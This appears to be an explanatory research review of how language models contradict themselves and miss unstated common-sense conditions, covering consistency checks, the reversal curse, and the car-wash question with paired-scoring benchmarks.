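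*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests models on riddles that need an inventive answer and on plain versions, which have no trick and a straightforward answer. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of the riddles correctly but only 30.1% of the plain versions, and it still looked for a trick in 78% of the plain versions. GPT-5.4 scored 91.1% on the riddles and 43.5% on the plain versions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved fewer riddles than either (81.3%) but more of the plain versions (61.6%).

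Differences that large can't be noise. The models may have memorized particular riddles, or they may have learned that anything phrased like a riddle needs a clever answer, a shortcut that would fail on plain questions. Either way, the failure is avoidable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.8% on the riddles and 91.1% on the plain versions, and looked for a trick in only 3% of the plain versions.

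## Fluent answers that contradict one another

Rewording a question tests whether a model gives the same answer twice. Different questions can also test consistency, because the answer to one can rule out some answers to another. If a whale is a mammal, for example, it can't be a fish. Language models sometimes give incompatible answers to such questions, each in clear and confident prose.

Fluency, truth, soundness and logical consistency are easy to confuse, but an answer can have some of them without the others. "A whale is a mammal, because every animal that lives in the sea is a mammal" is *fluent*, meaning that it reads like competent writing, and *true*, since whales are mammals. Its reasoning isn't *sound*, because soundness requires true premises from which the conclusion follows, and sardines live in the sea but aren't mammals. *Logical consistency* is agreement among a model's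 answers to related questions, so the model is inconsistent if it later calls the whale a fish. A model that calls the whale a fish and denies that it is a mammal is consistent but wrong both times. Sound reasoning can't lead to a false answer, but true premises can if the model draws the wrong conclusion from them, as in "Whales nurse their young, and only mammals do that, so a whale is a fish". A model can also give a true answer in broken English.

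True answers can never contradict each other. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one answer is false, even when nobody knows which.

### Checking answers against each other

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this fact to test models on questions that people can't grade. They write each check as a rule:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

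Here x₁ and x₂ are questions, and f(x) is the model's answer to x. P is a relation between the questions, which a person can verify, and Q is the relation that the correct answers must have if P holds. The table gives an example of each common kind of check.

| Kind of check | Questions | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | Will women hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035? Will they hold half or fewer? | The two probabilities add up to 100% |
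| A relation and its reverse | Who is Tom Cruise's mother? Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? | Each answer is the person named in the other question |
| A chain of comparisons | Is Everest higher than K2? Is K2 higher than Mont Blanc? Is Everest higher than Mont Blanc? | "Yes" to the first two requires "yes" to the third |
| Related probabilities | Will Argentina win the World Cup? Will it survive the group stage? | The second probability is at least as high as the first |
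| Producing and judging | Give two words that form a slant rhyme. Do these two words form a slant rhyme? | The model accepts its own example |

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) adds mutually exclusive categories and chains of membership. For example, if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a golden retriever is a mammal.

Ordinary scoring misses contradictions because it marks each answer separately. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about 100 claims and about their negations, and gets 90% of each set right. The two answers in a pair contradict each other when exactly one of them is right. If the errors are independent, this happens in 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 18% of pairs. At 99% accuracy it happens in 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. But errors needn't be independent:

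| How errors fall (accuracy 90%) | Both right | Contradiction | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 81 pairs | 18 pairs | 1 pair |
| Always on the same pairs | 90 pairs | 0 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Never on the same pair | 80 pairs | 20 pairs | 0 pairs |

Accuracy is the same in every row. A model that gets both questions wrong whenever it errs on a pair would pass every negation check and still be wrong about ten claims. If a benchmark includes only one question from each pair, its results can't reveal a contradiction.

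Training also misses these contradictions because it usually rewards each answer separately, according to Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. A model that shifts its answers towards each user's opinion can look reasonable in every conversation, and the problem shows only when conversations with different users are compared. They propose also rewarding groups of answers for being consistent with one another. They warn that a model could earn this reward by replying "I can't say" to everything, which would be consistent but useless. They also cite an experiment in which training for consistency made specially built test models more likely to agree with users.

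### Chess positions and forecasts

Fluri and colleagues tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person, contradicts itself. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the value of a position that has no pawns and no castling. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then gave Black a 0% chance after that move.

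Such blunders were rare, and giving the program eight times as much search reduced their number by a factor of 3 to 6.6. However, an algorithm that looked for troublesome positions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

They also asked two language models for forecasts. This table shows how often the models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
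|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For negation, a model that gave an event and its opposite a 60% chance each would be exactly at the limit of 0.2, because the second figure should be 40%. Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A). The check for this rule uses the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 reaches the limit. GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule is therefore partly due to a stricter measure.

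Randomness explained less than a fifth of the large paraphrase violations. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. With 104 paraphrased questions, that rise could be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that reducing one kind of contradiction reduces the others.

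### Double negatives

When questions have known answers, researchers can measure accuracy and contradiction together. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) built 350 families of five questions each. One family starts with "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and includes versions that use a double negative or ask whether someone who denied it would be wrong. Another starts with the rule that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and includes its contrapositive, the logically equivalent rule that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining.

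| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini (a reasoning model) | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen call the last column "consistency", but it also requires every answer to be correct. The difference between the columns is the share of families in which the model answered the original question correctly but got an equivalent or opposite question wrong. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini therefore contradicted itself in at least 38.6% of families. It had more trouble with logic than with unfamiliar wording, answering 98.7% of passive-voice versions correctly but only 72.4% of contrapositives.

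Reasoning didn't raise GPT-5.4's overall success rate, because two large changes cancelled out. On families with stacked negatives, its success rate rose from 50% to 94%. On those about "all" and "some", it fell from 92% to 20%, because the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, all of which had definite answers in the answer key. Some of those answers may be defensible, since in modern formal logic "all unicorns are white" doesn't imply that unicorns exist. With the "all" and "some" families removed, GPT-5.4 with reasoning got all five versions right 97.7% of the time.

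The questions came from templates, and multiple negatives are hard for people too. Gu and Chen did not test people, so their results show how often these models contradict themselves, but not whether they do so more often than a careful reader would.

### Facts that work in one direction

In the best-known failure of this kind, a model learns a relation in one direction but can't state it in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. Given a description, GPT-3 supplied the right name 96.7% of the time if the training text had put the description first, but never if it had put the name first. In the second case, it rated the right name as no more likely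 than a random one.

Larger models, more examples and extra paraphrases in the same order didn't help. Adding other facts in both orders, which might have taught the models that such sentences can be reversed, didn't help either.

When the sentence "A is B" was in the prompt, models could infer that B is A, so the failure comes from what training changes rather than from an inability to reason about identity. Learning to predict B after A changes how the model processes A but doesn't require it to predict A after B, so the model can recall the fact only when given A.

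The researchers also tested real facts by asking GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, yielding 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked to name the celebrity child of each of these parents, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. This comparison is less controlled than the experiment with invented facts because it included only parents GPT-4 had already named correctly, and the model's privacy training may have stopped it from answering some questions about people who aren't famous.

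One remedy is to train models on text in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reversed the word order of training text while keeping names intact, and their models did far better on reversed questions. However, the models may still not learn the two directions as a single fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models trained with related methods and found that their internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, as if the two had been stored separately.

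Newer models have much smaller gaps. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It separated errors on facts the model had never stored from errors on facts it had stored but could not reach from the question. To test storage, the study gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the missing word, or the passage followed by a question. A fact counted as stored if the model got either task right in most of eight tries without reasoning. It counted as known only if the model could correctly answer four questions about it, two in the order of the original text and two in reverse.

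The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning. GPT-5 could answer questions about 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original order, and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning before answering cut that gap from 9 points to 2. Rewording the question without changing the order made no significant difference to any of the models.

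In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models do link the two ends of a fact and merely struggle to recall one of them. But the models could also be checking each option in the direction they learned. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model that sees Oasis among the options can recall where Oasis first played. Reasoning could work the same way, with the model producing candidates and checking each one. Correct answers to these questions therefore don't rule out that the model stores the fact in only one direction.

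### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines contradictions between a model's explanation of a concept and its use of that concept. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, answered that it didn't.

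The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concept correctly 94.2% of the time. When they did, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example of the concept and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged whether an example fit the concept about 27% of the time. The paper reports this failure rate as 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 means guessing, and guessing is wrong half the time.

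In a separate test, each model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged its own work. GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini did so 1.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, disagreed with itself 2% of the time but failed 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. It seems to have been largely consistent but often wrong, and measuring self-agreement alone would not have revealed those errors.

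A similar gap appears when models are tested on what other people know and believe. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on one benchmark a Llama model recognised a character's state of mind 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time about how the character would behave or whether the behaviour was reasonable. The gap depends heavily on the test. On a second benchmark it ranged from about −1 to 8.5 points across models, and on a third a Qwen model did better at the applied questions than at the explicit ones.

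The most recent large test uses ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Normally, the solver only has to produce the second grid of a new pair. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) also tested whether models could write the rule as a program, judge five pairs, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first. On 400 public puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6% in the normal way but passed all five other tasks on only 37.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar normal score and passed all five on about 58%. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five on more than 8% of them.

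Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every task. A model that passed each of five tasks 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Results also vary by chance between attempts. In two runs, GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 and 188 puzzles, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. To separate the effect of varying the tasks from that of repetition, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had fully passed. One task repeated five times exposed a failure in 20.2% of trials, and five different tasks did so in 25.5%, so varying the tasks added only about five percentage points.

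Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict rules they have correctly written as programs. When the program was right and the answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a correct program gives correct results and a wrong answer will nearly always differ from them. The result does show that a model could find the right rule in one attempt and break it in another. Each attempt began again from the example grids, mostly with low reasoning effort, so the model had to rediscover the rule.

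### Arithmetic on impossible premises

A model's answer can also contradict the situation in the question when the model accepts a premise it should have rejected. Suppose a question says that a basket holds 12 eggs and Maria takes 15 of them, then asks how many are left. A model that answers "−3" has subtracted correctly, but a basket cannot hold a negative number of eggs.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned grade-school word problems into 389 questions that have no answer, and scored four models on whether they noticed. When a necessary quantity was missing, the models scored 92% to 95%. When the premise was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini scored only 7% to 8%, and in most of the remaining cases they calculated a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four at ordinary problems, scored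 47% on the questions with impossible premises.

The models may have objected less often to impossible quantities because an impossible quantity doesn't stop the calculation, as a missing one does. This explanation is more likely than the prompt's request for a final number discouraging objections, because the prompt made the same request when information was missing, and the models objected almost every time. These are older models, and another language model did the scoring, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

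Newer models can notice that a figure conflicts with the rest of a problem and still use it. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, which makes 498 pounds for Alex and 623 together. A note then gives Alex's recorded weight as 497. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all detected the mismatch. In ten tries each, GPT-5.5 adopted the recorded figure nine times, Gemini ten times and Claude three times. This is a single problem, and a person might also take the note as a correction. The right response would be to tell the user about the conflict, but a score based on the final number doesn't measure whether the model did so.

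### From contradiction to lack of understanding

Many people take such failures as proof that language models don't understand what they write. The argument has three premises:

1. Models contradict themselves and misapply concepts that they can define.
2. Someone who understood the subject wouldn't do this.
3. What shows a lack of understanding in a person shows the same lack in a model.

If all three are true, models don't understand, however high their scores. Mancoridis and colleagues defend a more careful conclusion, arguing that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake. If models can misunderstand in other ways, they can pass those questions without having the concept. That would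 make the exam a poor test of a model's understanding, but wouldn't establish that the model has none.

Every model in these studies sometimes contradicted itself, but the rate varied too much to support a general claim about language models. Self-disagreement ranged from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. None of the studies tested GPT-6 or the Claude Fable 5 models.

Human behaviour also casts doubt on the second premise. People recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and psychologists have found that recalling a sequence in reverse is generally harder. Calderon and colleagues compare the models' failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person knows the word but can't produce it, and point out that people often recognise an answer they couldn't recall. Still, Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark as a fall to zero. Mancoridis and colleagues gave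 examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give people the same tasks, so it remains uncertain how far people's use of a concept would differ from their definition of it on this test.

The gains from reasoning are relevant to the third premise. If a model contradicted itself because it lacked the knowledge it needed, reasoning should help little. In the Google study, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. When reasoning recovered a stored fact, the direct answer had been wrong because the model couldn't access what it had stored. This resembles the problem about Alice's brothers, where models could do every step but failed to combine them.

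Contradictions undermine the assumption that if a model answers one question correctly, it will also answer related questions correctly. A person who can name Tom Cruise's mother will almost certainly recognise whose mother she is, but a model answering without reasoning may not, so each direction needs its own test.

Reasoning can also hide an error. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions with an essential part missing or altered. In 78 cases, two reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one model without reasoning had rightly rejected. One of these definitions was of demand paging, which loads parts of a program into memory only when the program needs them. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the missing part in its reasoning and then marked the incomplete definition as correct. Filling the gap from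 background knowledge was a mistake here because the task was to find the gap, but a model must do this when a question leaves out something obvious, such as that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed.

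## Common-sense questions with an unstated condition

An *unstated condition* is a fact that the right answer depends on but the question leaves out because people take it for granted. For example, someone who asks where to buy milk tonight doesn't add that the shop has to be open. Common sense here means supplying these conditions. Everyday questions are full of them, and an answer that ignores them can be useless.

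*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) connects this difficulty with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. An AI system has no general method for working out which unstated facts matter to its task.

### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

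In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to many more systems. He works for Opper, a company that gives customers access to other companies' models, and his article promotes Opper's product. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 correctly chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

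A right answer didn't always take the car into account. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten later runs, it gave much the same argument but answered "walk".

Wunderlich also had a survey company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. Seven of the models scored higher over ten runs. Some people may have clicked without thinking, but if that were the only reason for wrong answers and everyone who paid attention said drive, 57% would have had to choose at random (1 − 0.57/2 = 0.715). So some people probably read the question differently, for example as being about how to reach a car already there, and others may have been misled by the short distance, as the models seem to have been. The survey didn't ask for reasons.

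### A nudge or a rule

One question can't show how a model arrives at its answer, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the distance to the car wash in *The Model Says Walk*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University. If a model applies the rule that the car must be at the car wash, it should answer "drive" whether the car wash is 10 metres or 10 kilometres away. If the condition only makes "drive" more likely, distance will still matter, and the model will answer "walk" when the car wash is close enough.

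They tested seven downloadable models at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. They measured each model's preference by the probabilities it gave to the two answers:

s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. Adding 0.7 to the score roughly doubles the odds of walking. These are the results for four of the models:

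| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Starts to prefer driving for coffee at | Starts to prefer driving for car wash at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

In all seven models, the preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as the preference for walking to the coffee shop, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97. The car-wash curve was lower by 2.0 to 10.1 on average, so the purpose of the trip had some effect. But a model following the rule that the car must be at the car wash would have favoured driving equally at every distance. Six of the seven recommended walking at short range and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

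GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at every distance, so it appears to follow the rule on the original question. Li and colleagues think it was right because it has little preference for walking. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, and a small nudge reversed it. The slope of its curve doesn't prove this, because a model that followed the rule might also become more confident with distance, since a long trip is a second reason to drive. Its results elsewhere are better evidence, as it answered correctly in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs and on only 48% of similar questions in another test by Li and colleagues.

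The researchers measured the probabilities immediately after the question, so the curves describe answers given without a chance to reason. A nudge can also be large enough to give the right answer every time. In a similar experiment, the researchers varied the price charged by a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service the person needed. The answers again tended to shift with the price, but five of six models chose the right business at every price.

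### Scoring a question together with its twin

As GPT-OSS-120B illustrates, a test made up only of questions like the car wash one can't show why a model says "drive". The model may recognise that the car has to be there, or it may just tend to recommend driving. Asking whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card can distinguish the two. The answer will change to "walk" if the model has thought about the car, but not if it simply favours driving.

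*Paired scoring* marks the two versions together. In each pair, one option respects the condition (driving to the car wash) and the other is the tempting shortcut (walking). Let p_A be the share of answers that choose the first option when the condition applies, and p_R the share that still choose it after an edit has removed the condition. Li and colleagues define

selectivity = p_A − p_R

paired score = ½ [p_A + (1 − p_R)]

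Ordinary scoring uses only p_A. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right option every time the condition applied, so its ordinary score is 1.00. But it also chose that option in 18% of answers when the condition was removed, so its paired score is ½ × (1.00 + 0.82) = 0.91. A model that always chose "drive" would also have an ordinary score of 1.00, but its paired score would be 0.50, the same as guessing, and its selectivity would be zero.

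Subtracting the paired score from the ordinary one gives

p_A − paired score = ½ [p_R − (1 − p_A)].

The first term in the brackets is how often the model applies a condition that isn't there, and the second is how often it misses a condition that is there. Ordinary scoring therefore inflates the score of a model that makes the first error more often than the second. For Opus 4.6, the difference is ½ × (0.18 − 0) = 0.09.

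To measure this on many questions, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios. Each has two versions that differ by a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", which removes the problem of carrying something heavy. In July 2026, they asked ten models each version seven times. The last column of the table shows the number of scenarios in which the model's most common answer was right in both versions.

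| Model | Ordinary score (p_A) | Condition applied when absent (p_R) | Paired score | Scenarios right both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.921 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.913 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.908 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.897 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.857 | 71 |
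| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.826 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.819 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.805 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.705 | 41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.933 | – |

All ten models score 4 to 11 percentage points higher under ordinary scoring. The ranking also changes, with Opus 4.6 falling from first to fourth, GPT-5.4 falling from seventh to ninth, and DeepSeek R1 rising from fifth to second. With 100 scenarios, the top five models' margins of error overlap, so their order is uncertain. But GPT-5.4's tendency to apply missing conditions is large, and it can't be seen in the model's ordinary score of 0.92.

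DeepSeek V4 Pro scores half a point above the human raters, well within the margin of error. The raters' score is also a little too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios and kept only those on which people mostly agreed. Fresh raters would probably do somewhat worse, so some of the other models may be closer to people than the table suggests. Ordinary scoring overstates people's performance too, by about 3 points compared with paired scoring, because the raters applied a condition that was absent in 9.8% of their judgements and overlooked one that was present in 3.5%.

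### Which conditions models miss

The scenarios in CORE-100 involve five kinds of condition. These are the average results for the ten models:

| Kind of condition | Example | Right when the condition applies | Applied when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | the car must be at the car wash | 73% | 19% |
| Capability | nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 92% | 21% |
| Validity | a car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 99.5% | 22% |
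| Scope | a petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 99.6% | 21% |
| Procedure | the shop is closed | 99.7% | 28% |

The models applied conditions that didn't exist about equally often in every group, but they missed real conditions mostly in the presence group, which includes the car wash question. When someone wanted new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

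Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models haven't solved the car-wash problem, but this is true of only some of the models they tested. On presence questions, GPT-5.4 scored 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored 96% and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100%. There were only 16 presence scenarios, and the models had to choose between two labelled options. Opus 4.6 scored 80.6% on presence questions in HOB, their other benchmark, where it could answer freely. None of the models tested is from the GPT-6 or Claude Fable families.

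HOB is broader than CORE-100, with 500 questions and 14 models, but less carefully controlled. Presence was again the hardest kind of condition for 12 of the 14 models. On 19 scenarios, HOB also varied how tempting the wrong answer was, for example by placing the car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% and then 84.3% as the temptation weakened, much as the distance curves would predict.

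### Knowing a fact without using it

A model that answers "walk" probably doesn't lack the relevant knowledge, since almost any chatbot can explain what happens at a car wash. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues propose that prominent details lead the model to start calculating before it has checked whether the plan can work. They call this salience bias.

The SaliTrap benchmark has 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, surrounded by numbers and practical details. For example, someone plans to carry water in a slotted spoon, or wants to light a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the request 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. Models tended to fail more often on requests with more numbers.

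These rates don't show how often chatbots fail in everyday use, because the researchers tested their questions on a strong model, kept those it got wrong, and rewrote some of the others to hide the problem better.

Models sometimes noticed the problem and complied anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44% of cases. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked again in other ways. When they asked only about the underlying fact, without the surrounding task, more than 90% of the answers were right. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only in part, because it covers only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem. Cases in which the model never noticed anything wrong made up 31% of all requests for Claude Opus 4.7 and more than half for several other models.

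The distance curves support a similar account for the car wash. Hiding the distance in the question moved all seven of Li and colleagues' models towards driving, while hiding the purpose of the trip had smaller effects in no consistent direction. In both studies, a number stated in the question influences the answer more than a condition the model has to supply.

### Prompts that help, until the prompt gets longer

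If the models have the knowledge, the right instructions might get them to use it. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a car wash 100 metres away, running each set of instructions 20 times:

| Instructions given before the question | Said drive |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| The model is an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 6 of 20 |
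| Adviser, plus four reasoning steps | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, reasoning steps and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

The four steps, describing the situation, task, action and result, come from a method for answering interview questions. Jo attributes the gain to the second step, in which the model has to write down what the person is trying to achieve. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Telling the model where the car was helped much less, though that fact is enough to answer correctly.

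The experiment began with a commercial product for job-interview coaching that had once answered "drive" when other chatbots answered "walk." Its instructions included the same four steps. When Jo tested the product again for a second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), its instructions had grown to more than 60 lines and it answered "walk." The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when the four steps were in a ten-line prompt. With the same steps inside the product's long prompt, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

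One answer suggests a reason. It opened with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. The long prompt told the model to lead with specifics, which may have made it answer before reasoning. Jo didn't test this by moving or removing that instruction, and the two prompts differ in many other ways. The long one casts the model as a candidate in a job interview and asks for most answers in 30 to 60 words. The experiment does show that a fix can work perfectly in a short prompt and fail in a product's long prompt.

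Both studies use a single question, and neither includes the gift card question, so a prompt that made the model answer "drive" to everything would also have scored 100%. When Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models with paired scoring, only one of the 12 combinations gave a clear improvement. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps, which resembles Jo's method, raised its selectivity by 0.04. The same prompt lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.06, although that change might be due to chance.

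A fourth prompt told the models to imagine that the most prominent thing or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 applied the condition when it was absent in 43% of answers, up from 12%. Its ordinary score barely changed, so testing only questions where the condition applied would not have revealed the problem.

The prompts Wu and colleagues tried have the same problem. Two models pointed out many more impossible requests when told to check first whether a request was feasible. But SaliTrap contains no feasible requests, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

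### Beyond the car wash

*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) tests for the same weakness in other situations, with 100 questions in 20 categories. One question asks whether to drive to the shop for a new battery when the car's battery is dead, and another asks whether to search the web for help when the internet connection is down. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best of the eight models tested. It answered correctly 80.3% of the time and got 74.0% of the questions right on every run. GPT-4o scored 39.7%.

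The category that resembles the car wash question was one of the two hardest, with an average score of 40%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got none of its questions right, and the other six models averaged about 53%. Each category has only five questions, and Tang reports no formal human baseline. The paper also describes ten runs per question, but its count of 300 responses per model implies only three. The difference matters because it is easier to answer correctly three times in a row than ten.

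Extended thinking raised the overall scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about 3 points each. It helped most with questions about what people mean in social situations, where the gains were 33 and 27 points, but lowered accuracy in some other categories.

SimpleBench has been running longer and includes newer models. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a description of the test by a research group that tracks AI progress, it consists of 213 questions about space, time and social situations, each with six possible answers. A model's score is its average accuracy over five runs. Scores have risen quickly:

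| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Human baseline | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The two highest scores come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which records the leaderboard as of 8 September. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. SimpleBench has now struck out the claim on its page that everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" frontier models.

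The human baseline is too rough to show exactly when models overtook people. Nine people answered 25 questions each. Even if their 225 answers were independent, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and differences between people make the real uncertainty larger. Claude Fable 5.1 leads the baseline by 2.9 points. The models also get a hint from the standard prompt, which tells them always to pick "the most realistic answer". But the rise in model scores from about 42% to 87% is far too large to be measurement error, and the best models now do about as well as ordinary people on this test, or better.

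### Are these trick questions?

Many people blamed the car-wash question itself. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it "stupid and unclear". People normally ask whether to walk or drive only when both would work, so a listener who assumes the question is sensible may look for a reading in which walking makes sense, such as one where the car is already at the car wash. More than a quarter of the people in the survey chose walking, so the possible ambiguity is a serious objection to using that question alone.

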